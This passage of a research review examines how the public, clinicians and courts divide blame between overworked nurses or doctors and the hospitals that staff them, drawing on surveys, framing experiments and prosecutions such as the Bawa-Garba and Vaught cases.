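The hijacking experiment by Woolfolk and colleagues comes closest to showing blame shift from one party to another, because Bill was blamed less and the hijackers more when they left him little or no choice. But the hijackers were individuals who wanted the victim dead, whereas a hospital that overloads a nurse almost never intends the resulting harm.

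Orders at work are a more ordinary form of constraint. Hamilton and Sanders (1995) surveyed people in Washington, Tokyo and Moscow about employees who did wrong because they were obeying a superior or going along with colleagues. Respondents were less willing to excuse people in authority than their subordinates. *Corporate Crime through Citizens' Eyes* reports on surveys of about 600 people in each of the same cities, so the evidence does not come only from students. Rank appears to affect how readily people accept an excuse. A ward manager who says her superiors gave her too few nurses may be excused less readily than the nurse who had to work the shift.

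Overload also differs from an order to do wrong. A supervisor who tells an employee to falsify a record has chosen the wrongful act. A hospital that assigns a nurse eight patients has made some omission unavoidable but left her to decide which. Observers can therefore blame the hospital because some care had to be missed, and the nurse for her decision about whose care to omit.

In *Hierarchical causal chaining*, Chomos (2018) studied how people divide responsibility along a chain of command. Her 528 participants read about a top manager and a middle manager whose decisions led to harm. The stories varied in whether each manager could foresee the harm, whether each had a choice, and whether each one's action was necessary for the harm or sufficient to cause it. Participants tended to hold the person closest to the harm most culpable. Choice and foreseeability mattered most after that, and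 necessity and sufficiency mattered less. Results varied widely with participants' attitudes and ways of thinking. Because there were 64 versions of the story, findings about particular combinations are less reliable than these general ones.

Both managers in Chomos's study were individuals, so it provides little evidence about how people blame organizations. But it identifies factors that could affect how much people blame an overseer such as a nurse. She is almost always closest to the harm, which makes people more likely to blame her. An impossible workload might reduce that blame because it limits her choice, whereas the hospital may have had a choice and foreseen the harm.

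People are therefore most likely to blame the hospital instead of the nurse when the workload clearly left her no way to do better and the hospital clearly chose that workload. They are more likely to blame both when they learn something bad about the hospital that did not limit what she could do.

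## How patients, the public and courts judge errors made under short staffing

The experiments so far asked people to judge invented characters, while surveys and court trials involve real errors and penalties. In the surveys below, many people who see overwork as a cause of medical errors still want to punish the person who made one. None of these surveys varied the workload, so they don't directly test whether overload changes whom people blame.

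### Blaming overwork and still punishing the individual

The most detailed evidence comes from two linked 2002 US surveys, one of 1,207 adults and one of 831 physicians. The questions were about preventable errors that cause serious harm, such as death or disability. *Views of practicing physicians and the public on medical errors* (Blendon, DesRoches and Brodie, 2002) reports the findings, and *Medical Errors* (Kaiser Family Foundation/Harvard School of Public Health, 2002) contains the complete answers.

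| | Public | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| **A very important cause of errors** | | |
| Overwork, stress or fatigue | 70% | 50% |
| Too few nurses in hospitals | 65% | 53% |
| Poor training | 54% | 28% |
| Uncaring health professionals | 47% | 15% |
| **A very effective way to reduce errors** | | |
| Requiring hospitals to develop systems to avoid errors | 74% | 55% |
| More hospital nurses | 69% | 51% |
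| Suspending the licenses of professionals who make errors | 50% | 3% |
| Government fines for professionals who make errors | 40% | 2% |

The public named overwork far more often than uncaring staff as a cause of errors, and most people wanted more nurses. Half of the public also thought it would be very effective to suspend the licenses of people who make errors. The published tables do not show how many people gave both answers, but the totals set a minimum. Among the public, 95% considered overwork at least a somewhat important cause, and 82% thought suspensions would be at least somewhat effective. At most 23% (5% + 18%) did not give both answers, so at least 77% did. Between 20% and 50% gave the strongest answer to both questions.

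Someone who thinks suspensions reduce errors might want an exhausted nurse off the ward because exhausted people are dangerous, without believing she deserves to be suspended. Physicians' answers about lawsuits show that beliefs about what reduces errors and what people deserve can differ widely. In the Kaiser Family Foundation's *4 in 10 of Public, More Than One-Third of Physicians Say They...* (2002), only 1% of physicians thought more malpractice suits would be very effective at reducing errors, but a majority thought that surgeons whose errors had serious consequences should be open to lawsuits.

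Respondents also had to choose whether mistakes by individual health professionals or by the institutions where they work were the more important cause of errors. Among the public, 55% chose individuals and 38% institutions. Physicians split almost the same way, 55% to 43%, although hardly any of them favoured suspensions. The question is a poor measure of blame. If a hospital gives a nurse too many patients and she misses a dose, a respondent could say that the nurse made the mistake but still hold the hospital responsible.

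### The nurse who did not catch the surgeon's mistake

The same surveys included a short case in which a surgeon overlooks a note in a 67-year-old man's medical record that he is allergic to an antibiotic. The surgeon orders the drug, and a nurse gives it. Half of the respondents read that the man got a rash and recovered, and the other half read that he stopped breathing and died. The nurse is the overseer here because she could have noticed the surgeon's mistake and did not.

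In the public survey, 91% of respondents said the surgeon had "a lot" of responsibility, 56% said the same of the hospital, and 50% of the nurse. Respondents rated each party separately, so they could hold all three responsible, and many evidently did. Whether the man died had little effect on these ratings but greatly changed the penalties people wanted.

| Public's judgment | Patient recovered | Patient died |
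|---|---|---|
| Surgeon has a lot of responsibility | 89% | 92% |
| Nurse has a lot of responsibility | 52% | 48% |
| Hospital has a lot of responsibility | 55% | 57% |
| Suspend the surgeon's license | 23% | 51% |
| Suspend the nurse's license | 13% | 30% |
| Remove the hospital's accreditation | 13% | 18% |
| Sue the surgeon | 31% | 70% |
| Sue the nurse | 15% | 25% |
| Sue the hospital | 26% | 51% |

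People answered questions about penalties for a party only if they held that party at least a little responsible. Among them, a death more than doubled support for suspending the surgeon or the nurse and nearly doubled support for suing the hospital, but it had little effect on support for removing the hospital's accreditation. Losing accreditation could close the hospital to everyone else, so people have good reason to hold back from that penalty. They can therefore hold a hospital responsible and want it to pay, yet be willing to stop only its staff from working.

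Physicians were much harder on the nurse than the public was. In the physicians' survey, 81% gave her a lot of responsibility, and only 45% said the same of the hospital. They may have had a clearer idea of her duties, since a nurse is expected to check for allergies before giving a drug. So knowing the work doesn't necessarily make observers more lenient if they mainly know what the worker is supposed to do. The patient-safety experts in the hospital-incident study by Lea and colleagues were more lenient than the public, but they had read what contributed to each incident. The allergy case includes no information about how many patients the nurse had or how long she had been on shift, so it is only an analogy for overload. It shows how people judge an overseer when they have no reason to think she was overloaded.

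People who had experienced an error, or whose relatives had, held nurses less responsible. Of the 528 such people in the public survey, 81% said the doctors had a lot of responsibility for the most recent error, 43% said the institution did, and 25% said the nurses did. Only 6% had sued. The survey cannot establish whether they blamed nurses less because of short staffing, since many of the errors may not have involved a nurse.

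### What comes to mind without a list

In the 2002 surveys, overwork was on a list the researchers supplied, and people may agree that it matters without ever having thought of it. Al-Mandhari, Al-Shafaee and colleagues (2008) also used a list in *A survey of community members' perceptions of medical errors in Oman*. They interviewed 212 households in two villages and analysed the answers of 165 people who said they knew what a medical error was. Of these, 48.5% chose uncaring professionals as a cause, 46% lack of training and 42% work overload. Only 13% chose a shortage of nurses.

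Earlier in the interview, the same people had explained in their own words what a medical error is. Many described the error itself, such as a wrong medication, but some described a cause instead. Of the 275 definitions, 14 mentioned ignorant doctors, 10 technical incompetence, 7 inexperienced doctors and 1 overloaded doctors. The interviewers had asked what an error is, not what causes it, and people from two villages near a university aren't a national sample. Even so, people who readily accepted overload as a cause when they saw it on a list almost never brought it up themselves. Relatives at a hospital bedside have no list to prompt them, so they may not think of overload either.

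*Americans’ Experiences with Medical Errors and Views on Patient Safety* (2017), from NORC and the IHI/NPSF Lucian Leape Institute, reports a survey of 2,536 US adults, 41% of whom had experienced an error in their own care or that of someone close to them. Those people chose an average of seven contributing factors from a list of 23, which was longer than the list used in the first US surveys fifteen years earlier. The most common choice was providers who did not pay attention to detail (69%), followed by providers not listening (59%) and poor training (58%). About half (49%) chose providers who were "overworked, stressed, distracted, or tired", but the list had no item for too few staff.

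Only 5% of respondents chose a single factor, and NORC and the institute conclude that the public does not attribute errors to "a few bad apples". But the researchers count inattention and poor training as failures of institutional support, while a patient who ticks "health care providers who do not pay attention to detail" is more likely to be thinking of a particular doctor or nurse. The item about overwork is also hard to interpret because it includes distraction, which may come from a nurse's phone rather than the workload her hospital sets.

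When an error had been reported, 76% of respondents said preventing a repeat was a major reason. For 31%, a major reason was to punish the person responsible or have them recognized as unsafe, and 22% said the same about the organization. Neither motive was common, and a respondent could have both.

When a survey asked the public who has a responsibility for ensuring a patient's safety, 94% of respondents named doctors, nurses and other providers, 89% named hospital leaders, and 66% named the government. In the terms used by Malle and colleagues, these answers show that most people think hospitals have an obligation to protect patients, but not whether they think hospitals have the capacity to do so. To blame a hospital when an overloaded clinician misses something, people would also have to believe that it could have provided more staff.

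Sometimes an organization cannot prevent short staffing. *Blame the Patient, Blame the Doctor or Blame the System?* (Daker-White, Hays and colleagues, 2015) combined 48 qualitative studies of safety in primary care, such as family doctors' practices. The main threats to safety seemed to come from things like resources, working hours and access to services, which an individual practice may be unable to change, especially in a public health system. If a practice can show that it had no money for another nurse, an observer may excuse both the practice and the nurse and blame the government that set the budget. The finding is about where risks come from, so it applies to blame only by analogy.

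### An honest account after the error

How a professional responds to an error also affects how people want to punish it. Schwappach and Koeck (2004), in *What makes an error unacceptable?*, tested this with 1,017 participants from a German internet panel. They used a factorial survey, which presents vignettes that vary in several details at once. The severity of the outcome mattered most to what participants thought should happen next. But when the outcome was severe, an honest, empathic and accountable response from the physician lowered the probability that participants would support strong sanctions by 59%. Participants also noticed when the physician avoided the word "error". Their own characteristics made little difference.

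This experiment was about how physicians handle harm, so it is only an analogy for overload, but it points to a difficulty for an overloaded nurse. The family may never learn that she had eight patients unless she tells them, but if she begins with the staffing, she may sound as though she is refusing to answer for the missed check. Schwappach and Koeck see the same difficulty for hospitals, arguing that those adopting a system approach will succeed only if they make it clear to patients who is accountable. A family told only that "the system failed" may blame the nurse because she is the person they know.

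An experiment could separate these possibilities by independently varying whether the nurse accepts responsibility and whether she mentions her workload. If mentioning the workload helped only when she also accepted responsibility, it would matter who told the family about the staffing. The same facts might help her more if they came from the hospital, because it would not escape blame by disclosing them.

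### Did most Chinese patients blame the physician?

In a survey of patients at 103 Chinese hospitals, 56.9% attributed negative events entirely to physicians, which appears to show very little sympathy for overstretched staff. *Influence of medical humanization on patients’ attribution in negative medical situations* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is based on 2,256 valid questionnaires collected between September 2019 and February 2020.

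The questionnaire cannot support that claim. Patients rated the cause of each of four situations on a scale from 1 ("attributing to others or environmental factors") to 5 ("attributing to oneself"). A low score means only that patients did not blame themselves. Someone who blamed a rude doctor would answer 1, and so would someone who blamed the hospital for giving the doctor a hundred patients that day.

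The situations also made that answer likely. In one, a treatment had an unsatisfactory result. In the other three, the doctor was impatient, asked few questions and explained little, or was indifferent when the patient's turn finally came. Few patients would blame themselves for these. A doctor with a crowded waiting room may well behave in all three ways, but the questionnaire included nothing about how busy the doctor was. None of the situations involved a death, and people may forgive a hurried consultation more readily than a fatal mistake.

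Wang and colleagues found that patients who thought staff treated them humanely attributed slightly less of the cause to factors outside themselves. The correlation was 0.159, so this perception accounted for less than 3% of the variation in patients' answers. These results do not show how Chinese patients divide blame between a doctor and a hospital.

### How clinicians divide the blame

Doctors may blame themselves even though they know their workload firsthand. *On the prospects for a blame-free medical culture* (Collins, Block and colleagues, 2009) drew on interviews with 163 American physicians who had cared for 66 dying patients at two teaching hospitals. The physicians blamed themselves most forcefully, sometimes for decisions in which they had little say. One recalled that as a third-year student with five people above her, she knew "logically" that she was not to blame but felt guilty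 anyway.

Physicians mentioned causes such as lack of time, but without anger. One of them explained an error by saying "It was July", the month when new trainees start work in American hospitals. This could have led to a complaint about the hospital, which decides how closely to supervise its new trainees, but the physician offered it as an excuse without blaming anyone. Physicians blamed specific colleagues only as a last resort, usually after a clear breach of standards, and often forgave them soon afterwards.

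Collins and colleagues suggest that self-blame lasts because it gives physicians a lesson and lets them believe they can prevent the next death. A doctor who blames the system for failures would also have to credit it for successes. Self-blame also brings forgiveness, because colleagues tend to support someone who has accepted responsibility. The German participants were likewise milder toward physicians who did so. An overloaded clinician who wants sympathy therefore has a reason to admit the error without mentioning the workload.

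The interviews were about deaths between 1999 and 2001. The themes come from 75 of the interviews, all at one hospital, and from the researchers' own clinical experience. The themes describe how physicians talked about blame but do not measure how blame changed with workload.

Employers may reinforce the habit. In *Survey on patient safety climate in public hospitals in China*, 76% of respondents said that a person found making a mistake would be disciplined, and 59% said that when pressure built up, managers wanted them to work faster even if it meant taking shortcuts that could harm patients. If everyone answered both questions, at least 35% reported both discipline for mistakes and pressure to work in ways that make mistakes more likely.

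Hospitals that do not punish anyone may still direct their remedies at individual staff. Webster (2022), in *Existing Knowledge of Medication Error Must Be Better Translated Into Improved Patient Safety*, describes a ten-year study of 7,072 incident reports from surgery and critical care, after which hospitals took 4,223 corrective measures. The five most common were discussion at meetings about deaths and complications, email alerts, new or revised protocols, changes of material or supplier, and more training; adding staff was not among them. Webster notes that all except the change of material or supplier rely on staff trying harder. Some of the incidents may have had nothing to do with staffing, but an email telling a nurse to be careful does not help her when her load ratio is 1.25, and reading it adds to her work.

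### Two prosecutions

In 2011, six-year-old Jack Adcock died in an English hospital under the care of Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor. According to Webster, Bawa-Garba was in sole charge of six wards with no senior doctor to help her, and the computer system for laboratory results was not working. She made mistakes in Jack's care, including with his medication. A jury convicted her of manslaughter, and she and a senior nurse lost their professional registration.

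In August 2018, the Court of Appeal restored a tribunal's decision to suspend Bawa-Garba for a year instead of striking her off the medical register. Her conviction stood, but the judges held that the tribunal had been entitled to consider the failings around her when it chose the penalty.

Webster thinks any doctor in her place would have been "dangerously overstretched". If so, her workload may have been structurally impossible, although nobody has calculated a load ratio for it. That would be a strong excuse for never reaching a patient but a weaker one for a wrong decision at the bedside, because an observer can accept that no one could have looked after six wards and still expect the doctor to treat the child in front of her correctly. But the load arguably affected her decisions at the bedside too, since she had to make them about Jack without prompt laboratory results, without a senior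 colleague to question them, and with five other wards to think about. How much this excuses her depends on whether a competent doctor in the same position would have made the same mistakes.

In March 2022, a Tennessee jury found RaDonda Vaught, a former nurse, guilty of criminally negligent homicide after a medication error killed a 75-year-old patient. Webster presents this as another prosecution for a simple human error. The verdict shows that an unintended error can lead to a conviction, but because Webster does not describe Vaught's workload, the case does not show how jurors treat an overloaded nurse.

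Each prosecution is a single case, and Webster is not neutral about them, since he argues for redesigning hospital systems and owns a small share of a company that makes anaesthesia record systems. His argument against blame is strongest on prevention. Punishing Bawa-Garba did not give the next junior doctor a senior colleague or a working computer, and he says the conditions behind the death have received little attention. His evidence does not establish his conclusion that the case has left patients in the United Kingdom substantially less safe, because he reports no measurement of safety before and after it.

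Some working conditions excuse an error more than others. Webster cites a study in which hospital interns on traditional schedules, with several shifts a month of more than 24 hours, had a 21% greater chance of making serious medication errors than interns without such shifts. For every 100 serious errors on the easier schedule, there would be 121 on the harder one, so the long shifts account for 21 of the 121, or about a sixth. If an overseer has half an excuse when the workload causes half of the risk, an intern on the long schedule has about a sixth of one. A doctor who had to cover six wards at once could have a much larger excuse if the problem was that she could not get to a patient.

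Webster also compares fatigue to drunkenness. After about 17 hours of work, people perform roughly as poorly as someone over the legal alcohol limit for driving, and no hospital would let a drunk doctor treat patients. But a drunk doctor chose to drink, while a doctor in her eighteenth hour is usually there because someone scheduled her, so people who judge by the cause of the impairment would often blame the hospital.

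### Why verdicts and survey answers differ

A criminal trial is like a study that measures blame for only one party. Jurors could excuse Bawa-Garba or Vaught by acquitting her, but they could not convict either hospital, because neither was on trial. The two convictions therefore don't show how much the jurors blamed the hospitals. A juror could have thought the hospital was more to blame than the defendant and still voted to convict her.

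Respondents in 2002 gave their views on lawsuits, fines, license suspensions and further training, but not on criminal prosecution, which both Bawa-Garba and Vaught faced. When the patient died, 51% of those who held the surgeon responsible wanted the surgeon's license suspended, the penalty Bawa-Garba eventually received. Support for suspending the nurse was only 30%, but that nurse was following a surgeon's order, so the figure is a poor guide to what people would have wanted for Vaught.

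The cases that reach a courtroom also don't represent errors in general. Both of these began with a death. In the allergy case, a death left people's views about responsibility almost unchanged but made them want much harsher penalties. The Court of Appeal similarly separated responsibility from punishment when it let the conviction stand but allowed the working conditions to reduce the penalty. Workload might also lower the punishment the public wants for a nurse without changing how responsible people think she is. If so, a study that measured only responsibility would miss the effect.

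Punishing staff for errors can also discourage them from writing down what went wrong and how many patients they had at the time, so evidence that would excuse the next person is lost. Webster reports widespread concern among British doctors after the Bawa-Garba case that prosecutors could use their written reflections on their practice against them. In *Patient safety culture as perceived by operating room professionals*, all 13 participants linked the under-reporting of errors to blame and fear of punishment, and 8 were unhappy with how much work they had to handle in a shift.

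## Does describing the system instead of the person move blame?

Most people learn about an error from someone else's account of it. A reporter can describe a hospital death as one nurse's missed check or as the latest of several deaths on wards with too few nurses. In experiments, accounts that focus on the system tend to make people more eager to change it. There is much weaker evidence that they reduce blame for the individual or increase blame for the organization. All of this evidence applies to overload only by analogy.

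### The same event, told two ways

An episodic account focuses on one event and the people in it, while a thematic account treats the event as part of a wider pattern. Simmons (2019), in *Crisis and Confidence*, illustrates the difference with news about homelessness. Audiences tend to blame the family when a story follows one homeless family, but they tend to see a policy that needs reform when the story gives statistics or discusses welfare cuts.

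An episodic story about the nurse with eight patients would describe the check she missed and what happened to the patient in the sixth bed. A thematic story would explain that nurses on her ward usually have eight patients and that others have missed checks too. Someone who reads the thematic story might blame the nurse less, blame the hospital more, or support a legal limit on patients per nurse. Researchers have to measure these responses separately, because a person can support the limit and still want this nurse suspended. Many people in the 2002 US surveys seem to have thought that way.

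Thematic accounts also tend to include facts that episodic ones leave out. If readers blame the nurse less after learning that she had eight patients, they may be responding to that fact rather than to the story's emphasis.

### What people want fixed

In a set of experiments reported in *Choosing remedies after accidents*, Morris, Moore and Sim (1999) gave every participant the same story and changed only what they thought about. In the story, the assembly line at a lawn mower factory had begun to deliver mowers unevenly. Workers had to rush to finish one mower before the next arrived, then waited a long time for another. Some began reaching up the line to start early, although the foreman had warned them not to. One of them, Paul, lost his balance and caused a mower to fall on delicate instruments. Paul's job resembles one whose load ratio rises above 1 for a few minutes at a time.

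When 54 students rated two approaches to preventing such accidents, they thought changing the work environment would be far more effective than changing the workers (5.51 against 3.31 out of 7). Before proposing changes, 58 management students completed a sentence beginning "If only". Of the 27 who wished that Paul had not reached up the line, 56% then proposed changing the workers' behaviour, compared with 13% of the 23 who wished for a better assembly line.

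Those students might have favoured retraining anyway. In a further experiment, the researchers therefore had 62 students imagine a different action by the worker, a different environment, or neither. Students who imagined a different environment rated redesigning the line at 6.21, against 5.35 for those who imagined a different action. They rated retraining lower, at 4.37 against 5.06, but that difference was not statistically significant. Thinking about the environment increased support for redesigning the line but did not clearly reduce support for retraining the workers. The students did not rate how much Paul was to blame.

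*Accident Report Interpretation* (2018) reports a similar pattern among 93 construction company employees who deal with accidents at work. Each read one of three versions of a report on a real accident and recommended ways to prevent another. The original concentrated on workers' errors. One rewritten version analysed conditions such as tools, briefings and the work environment, and the other gave each person's account in full. Readers of the original aimed 28% of their recommendations at the people involved, compared with 8% and 5% for readers of the rewritten versions.

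The difference is large, but the rewritten reports also contained facts missing from the original. Recommendations aimed at people included training, and only four called for punishment, all from readers of the original. Even readers of the original directed most of their recommendations at the system. The statistical test appears to treat recommendations as independent, although each participant made about three, so it probably overstates how certain the result is.

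Professional advice on discussing medical errors is also based mostly on evidence about what people want changed. Hendricks, O'Neil and Volmert (2019) wrote *How to Talk about Patient Safety* for a Massachusetts state agency on behalf of FrameWorks, a group that studies public communication. They recommend explaining what causes errors and how a particular change would prevent them, instead of dwelling on cases of harm. They held interviews and group discussions and ran two survey experiments with 6,188 US adults. Some respondents read only about an invented "Patient Safety Initiative" of four policies. Others read about the same policies with an added explanation, metaphor or change of tone.

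The most effective metaphor was a comparison with aviation, where crews use checklists and controllers look out for hazards. People who read it understood systemic causes better and were more likely to agree that the policies would reduce errors. They were also slightly more willing to pay higher taxes for them, though that result fell just short of statistical significance. An optimistic tone increased support for policies such as requiring medical facilities to collect data on errors, while a tone of crisis had no effect on any outcome.

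Respondents did not rate how much they blamed a particular clinician or hospital. In the closest question, they chose which of three things was most responsible for medical errors: professionals not feeling free to speak up, not following supervisors' orders closely enough, or not caring enough. The first answer points to a hospital's culture, but all three describe what staff do, and none mentions their workload. Hendricks and colleagues also say that talking about faulty systems can make clear that professionals aren't to blame. That may be true, but the surveys cannot confirm it because they tested support for policies and understanding of causes.

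Another difficulty is that people in their research on public attitudes assumed that medical professionals were bound to be overloaded and that nobody could change this. Someone who believes that may excuse both the nurse and the hospital, since neither seems able to prevent the overload. A story about nurses everywhere having too many patients could strengthen this belief.

### Whom people blame

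Goddard, Ralph and colleagues (2019) measured blame in an experiment in which 999 people read one of three news accounts of a car hitting a pedestrian. According to Gizmodo, the version most like ordinary local news focused on the pedestrian, called the crash an "accident" and mentioned dark clothing. A second version focused on the driver, and a third connected the crash to others. Pedal Love's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), a tip sheet for journalists, reports that focusing on the driver cut blame for the victim by 30%. The third version helped readers identify other causes and increased their support for sidewalks, crosswalks and lower speeds.

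The 30% fall is substantial, but it came from drawing attention to another individual, the driver, so it doesn't show that readers shifted blame to the authority that designed the road. Similarly, a story about a missed check that focused on a doctor's mistake might reduce blame for the nurse without increasing blame for the hospital. The dark clothing also gave readers a reason to blame the pedestrian, so emphasis may not explain the whole effect.

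Simmons measured blame for both an individual and the people in charge of him. His 708 participants, students at two US universities, read about a white police officer who killed an unarmed black man reaching for his phone. One group read only the facts. Others also read a quotation that either praised the officer's training and record (episodic) or described an almost entirely white force in a mostly black community (thematic). Two more groups read both quotations, in different orders. The students then ranked the victim, the officer, the police chief, the mayor and local residents by how much each was to blame.

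Simmons reports a coefficient, b, for each party compared with the victim. The probability that a student blamed that party more than the victim is e^b / (1 + e^b), which gives the following results for two groups of students:

| Probability of being blamed more than the victim | Facts only | Officer praised | Racial disparity described |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Liberal students** | | | |
| Officer | 86% | 81% | 82% |
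| Chief or mayor | 27% | 28% | 51% |
| **White students who were not liberal** | | | |
| Officer | 28% | 47% | 56% |
| Chief or mayor | 9% | 9% | 20% |

Among liberal students, the thematic version seems to have moved some blame from the officer to his superiors. But few of the framing effects were statistically significant, and Simmons calls the evidence inconclusive. The shifts may also be unreliable, since praising the officer apparently made the other students blame him more. Rankings can also exaggerate how much blame moves, just as dividing 100 points of blame does.

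Framing had no detectable effect on punishment either. About half of the liberal students wanted the officer prosecuted whichever version they read, while the most common choice for the chief was a reprimand. Simmons suggests that students may already have held strong views about police shootings. Fewer people have firm views about nurse staffing, so framing might have more effect there. His thematic version also gave readers no reason to excuse the individual, unlike a story about overload, because it hinted that the officer and the department might both be biased.

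The experiment closest to nursing is Pang's *Emotional reactions to news coverage of medical errors* (2018), in which 245 participants read episodic or thematic stories designed to make them either angry or afraid. Stories that provoked anger produced more negative attitudes towards the health professionals responsible and more support for punitive policies. The effect of anger on those attitudes did not differ significantly between episodic and thematic stories, although the difference came close to significance.

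Anger also led indirectly to more support for policies meant to prevent errors. Readers may therefore want both to punish staff and to fix the hospital. If so, a story about short staffing that angers readers could help the ward get more nurses but make things worse for the nurse who missed the check. Pang measured attitudes towards professionals, which are related to blame but not the same, and the experiment does not show whether readers shifted blame to hospitals.

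### The "human error" label

The label "human error" points to a person but leaves out what else that person had to do at the time. *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability* (Fausey and Boroditsky, 2010) reports three studies in which small changes in the description of an accident influenced how much participants blamed the people involved and how much they wanted those people to pay.

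But the label does not necessarily protect the organization. *Psychology of Blame*, an article from the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, describes research in which people held an organization more responsible for an accident caused by human error than for one caused by a technical fault. Observers may treat an employee's act as the organization's own, as the residents of Kashiwa seemed to do with the speeding driver.

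However, the comparison with a technical fault is of little use for understanding overload. A broken machine may seem to be nobody's fault, though Aerossurance points out that such faults usually result from decisions about design or maintenance. Researchers would have to compare "human error" with "one nurse had eight patients" to learn how the label affects blame for an overloaded nurse.

Labels like this persist even where people have learned to look for other causes. Safety courses now teach that accidents have many interacting causes, but managers still concentrate on individuals, Holden notes in *People or systems?* (2009). He suggests that blaming people is both a basic psychological tendency and an industry norm. If he is right, the first account of an accident will often be about a person because its writers habitually look for one.

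### Who gives the account

Pointing to the system can sound like an excuse when the speaker benefits from that explanation. Lozano and Laurent (2019), in *The effect of admitting fault versus shifting blame*, gave 179 people a news story about a chief executive whose company had launched a website that failed. Depending on the version, he blamed outside contractors, took full responsibility, or said nobody was at fault because technology is hard to predict. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much he was trying to avoid blame and protect his image, and how surprising his response was.

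| Executive's response | Avoiding blame | Surprising |
|---|---|---|
| Blamed the contractors | 6.28 | 2.99 |
| Said it was nobody's fault | 5.27 | 2.67 |
| Took responsibility | 2.62 | 5.25 |

The "nobody's fault" response is similar to a hospital saying only that "the system failed". Participants saw the response as self-protective, though less so than blaming the contractors. They did not rate how much the executive or the contractors were to blame, so the experiment cannot show whether his accusation shifted blame to the contractors. People may believe an accusation even if they see it as self-serving.

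Reading about an honest executive did not make participants trust other executives more either. They then read about a flood at another company's plant and judged whether its chief executive would shift blame. They expected this more after reading about the executive who took responsibility (5.14) than after reading about the one who blamed the contractors (4.56). This suggests people may treat candour as an exception. The public might believe a hospital that admits to short staffing without becoming less suspicious of the next hospital.

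Employers sometimes have a ready-made reason to blame staff. ISHN's *Blame the worker*, a safety trade press article, describes companies that have rules workers rarely or never follow and that punish nobody until there is a serious accident. It also describes the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers and which early explanations blamed on "surprising and deeply disturbing" mistakes by refinery workers. A rule that nurses must complete every check would work like the rules that workers rarely follow. At a load ratio of 1.25, someone must break it on every shift, so the hospital could always find a violation after a death. The article gives cases but no evidence about how the public responds when a firm blames its staff.

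*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a lawsuit by families of patients insured by UnitedHealth. The families allege that an algorithm, nH Predict, systematically denied care that physicians had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made all the coverage decisions. If a court found those decisions wrong, this defence would make the reviewers look responsible, even though it doesn't accuse them of anything. An observer would then need to know how many cases each reviewer had and how much time they had for each case.

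An employer can also describe a system in which it plays no part. News reports often attribute factory closures to foreign competition, costly government policies or changing markets, and Brutger and Guisinger (2021) argue that such explanations change whom the public holds responsible. A hospital could similarly blame a national shortage of nurses.

Independent investigators have less reason to slant their account than the nurse or the hospital, so people may trust them more. None of these experiments tested this by presenting the same facts and changing only their source. In the hospital-incident study by Lea and colleagues, every participant read an investigation's findings, so there was no comparison group to show the findings' effect. A proper test would attribute the same facts about eight patients to the nurse, the hospital or an outside investigator.

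### How long the effect might last

The students, the construction employees and the people in the FrameWorks surveys all answered soon after reading, and the researchers did not check later whether the effects lasted. Real audiences also hear competing accounts. In Simmons's study, the probability that liberal students blamed the officer more than the victim was 86% with no quotation. When students read both quotations, it was 87% if the praise came first and 81% if it came second.

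The order could matter more when the accounts arrive months apart. A family may hear on the first day that a nurse missed a check, and learn about the staffing only when an inquiry reports a year later. Morris and colleagues argue that an early focus on someone's action "locks in" and carries through to the choice of remedy. If blame works the same way, the inquiry would have to change a judgment the family had held for a year.

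## Which facts about a workload point to the organization

An inquiry into a nurse's missed check may report dozens of facts about staffing, but only some are cues, meaning facts that can change whom an observer blames. Few cues both excuse the nurse and count against the hospital. The six below are the main candidates, though the evidence for them consists of analogies and single cases, not direct experiments.

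### A load figure and its benchmark

Most people don't know how many patients one nurse can look after, so "she had eight patients" means little to them without a comparison. PSNet's *Nursing and Patient Safety*, from a US government website on health care safety, suggests that five may be appropriate on an acute medical or surgical ward. Compared with that, eight looks like too many for anyone, which helps to excuse the nurse. It also counts against the hospital, because its managers could have looked up the same number.

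The right number of patients per nurse depends on the ward. For intensive care, PSNet gives one or two. The nurse in the AJN Off the Charts account had three when she made her medication error, which is above that range even though it sounds light to an outsider. A hospital can also meet a benchmark that counts patients and still assign more work than anyone could finish. For example, five patients who each need 110 minutes of care in a 480-minute shift give a load ratio of 550 / 480 = 1.15.

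Without a benchmark, people may take a sign of overload as a sign of haste. The American College of Radiology's ACR Bulletin (2020) describes a Florida lawsuit over a man who had hit his head. A radiologist read CT scans of his head and neck and allegedly missed bleeding inside the skull. The man went home, got worse and died. The plaintiff's lawyer obtained a record of the radiologist's keystrokes, which showed that the radiologist had spent 6 minutes and 27 seconds on 691 images, or about half a second per image. The lawyer called this pace "insanity", according to Radiology Business' *$2M settlement after subpoena of radiologist’s keystrokes finds lax CT reading*.

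The case ended in a $2 million settlement, so no jury decided whether the radiologist had been careless. Health Imaging's *Seconds spent interpreting CT scans results in $2M settlement to widow* reports that the hospital group has to pay, even though the argument was about the radiologist's speed, which shows that payment is a poor guide to blame.

Half a second per image may not be fast. Radiologists scroll through a scan much as they would watch a film, according to the ACR Bulletin, and there is no standard for how long they should take. The figure also doesn't show how many other scans were waiting. If, hypothetically, his employer expected him to read 60 such cases in seven hours, he would have seven minutes for each, or 0.6 seconds per image, and the keystroke record would show him keeping roughly to schedule.

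In a Georgia case, the plaintiff's lawyer did have a benchmark for reading time and used it against the individual radiologist. The radiologist, working overnight from Thailand, had reported that the spine of a man who had fallen downstairs was normal. An emergency physician removed the man's neck brace, and the man lost the use of his arms and legs. According to Radiology Business' *Criticisms over teleradiologist’s quick CT read convince jury to OK $15.5M malpractice*, the lawyer showed that the radiologist had read two scans in about five minutes, and cited a New Zealand study in which the average radiologist took more than 15 minutes to read both. The jury awarded $15.5 million. The legal standard of gross negligence may also have influenced the award, according to Carey's *Teleradiology misread lawsuit results in over $15M jury award*.

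The same benchmark could have been used as evidence against an employer. If two scans need 15 minutes and an employer sends a new pair every five minutes, the load ratio is 15 / 5 = 3. Spending five minutes on a pair can look like carelessness or overload, depending on how many scans the radiologist had to read.

The ACR Bulletin cites a small study in which five radiologists made more major errors when they read faster than they normally did. Researchers quoted in Health Imaging's *Malpractice watchers* are right that a jury "lacks a yardstick" for reading time, but they go too far when they argue that a radiologist's speed has no bearing on the quality of care. Denying that speed matters may help a radiologist in court, but it also removes the best argument against an employer who demands speed.

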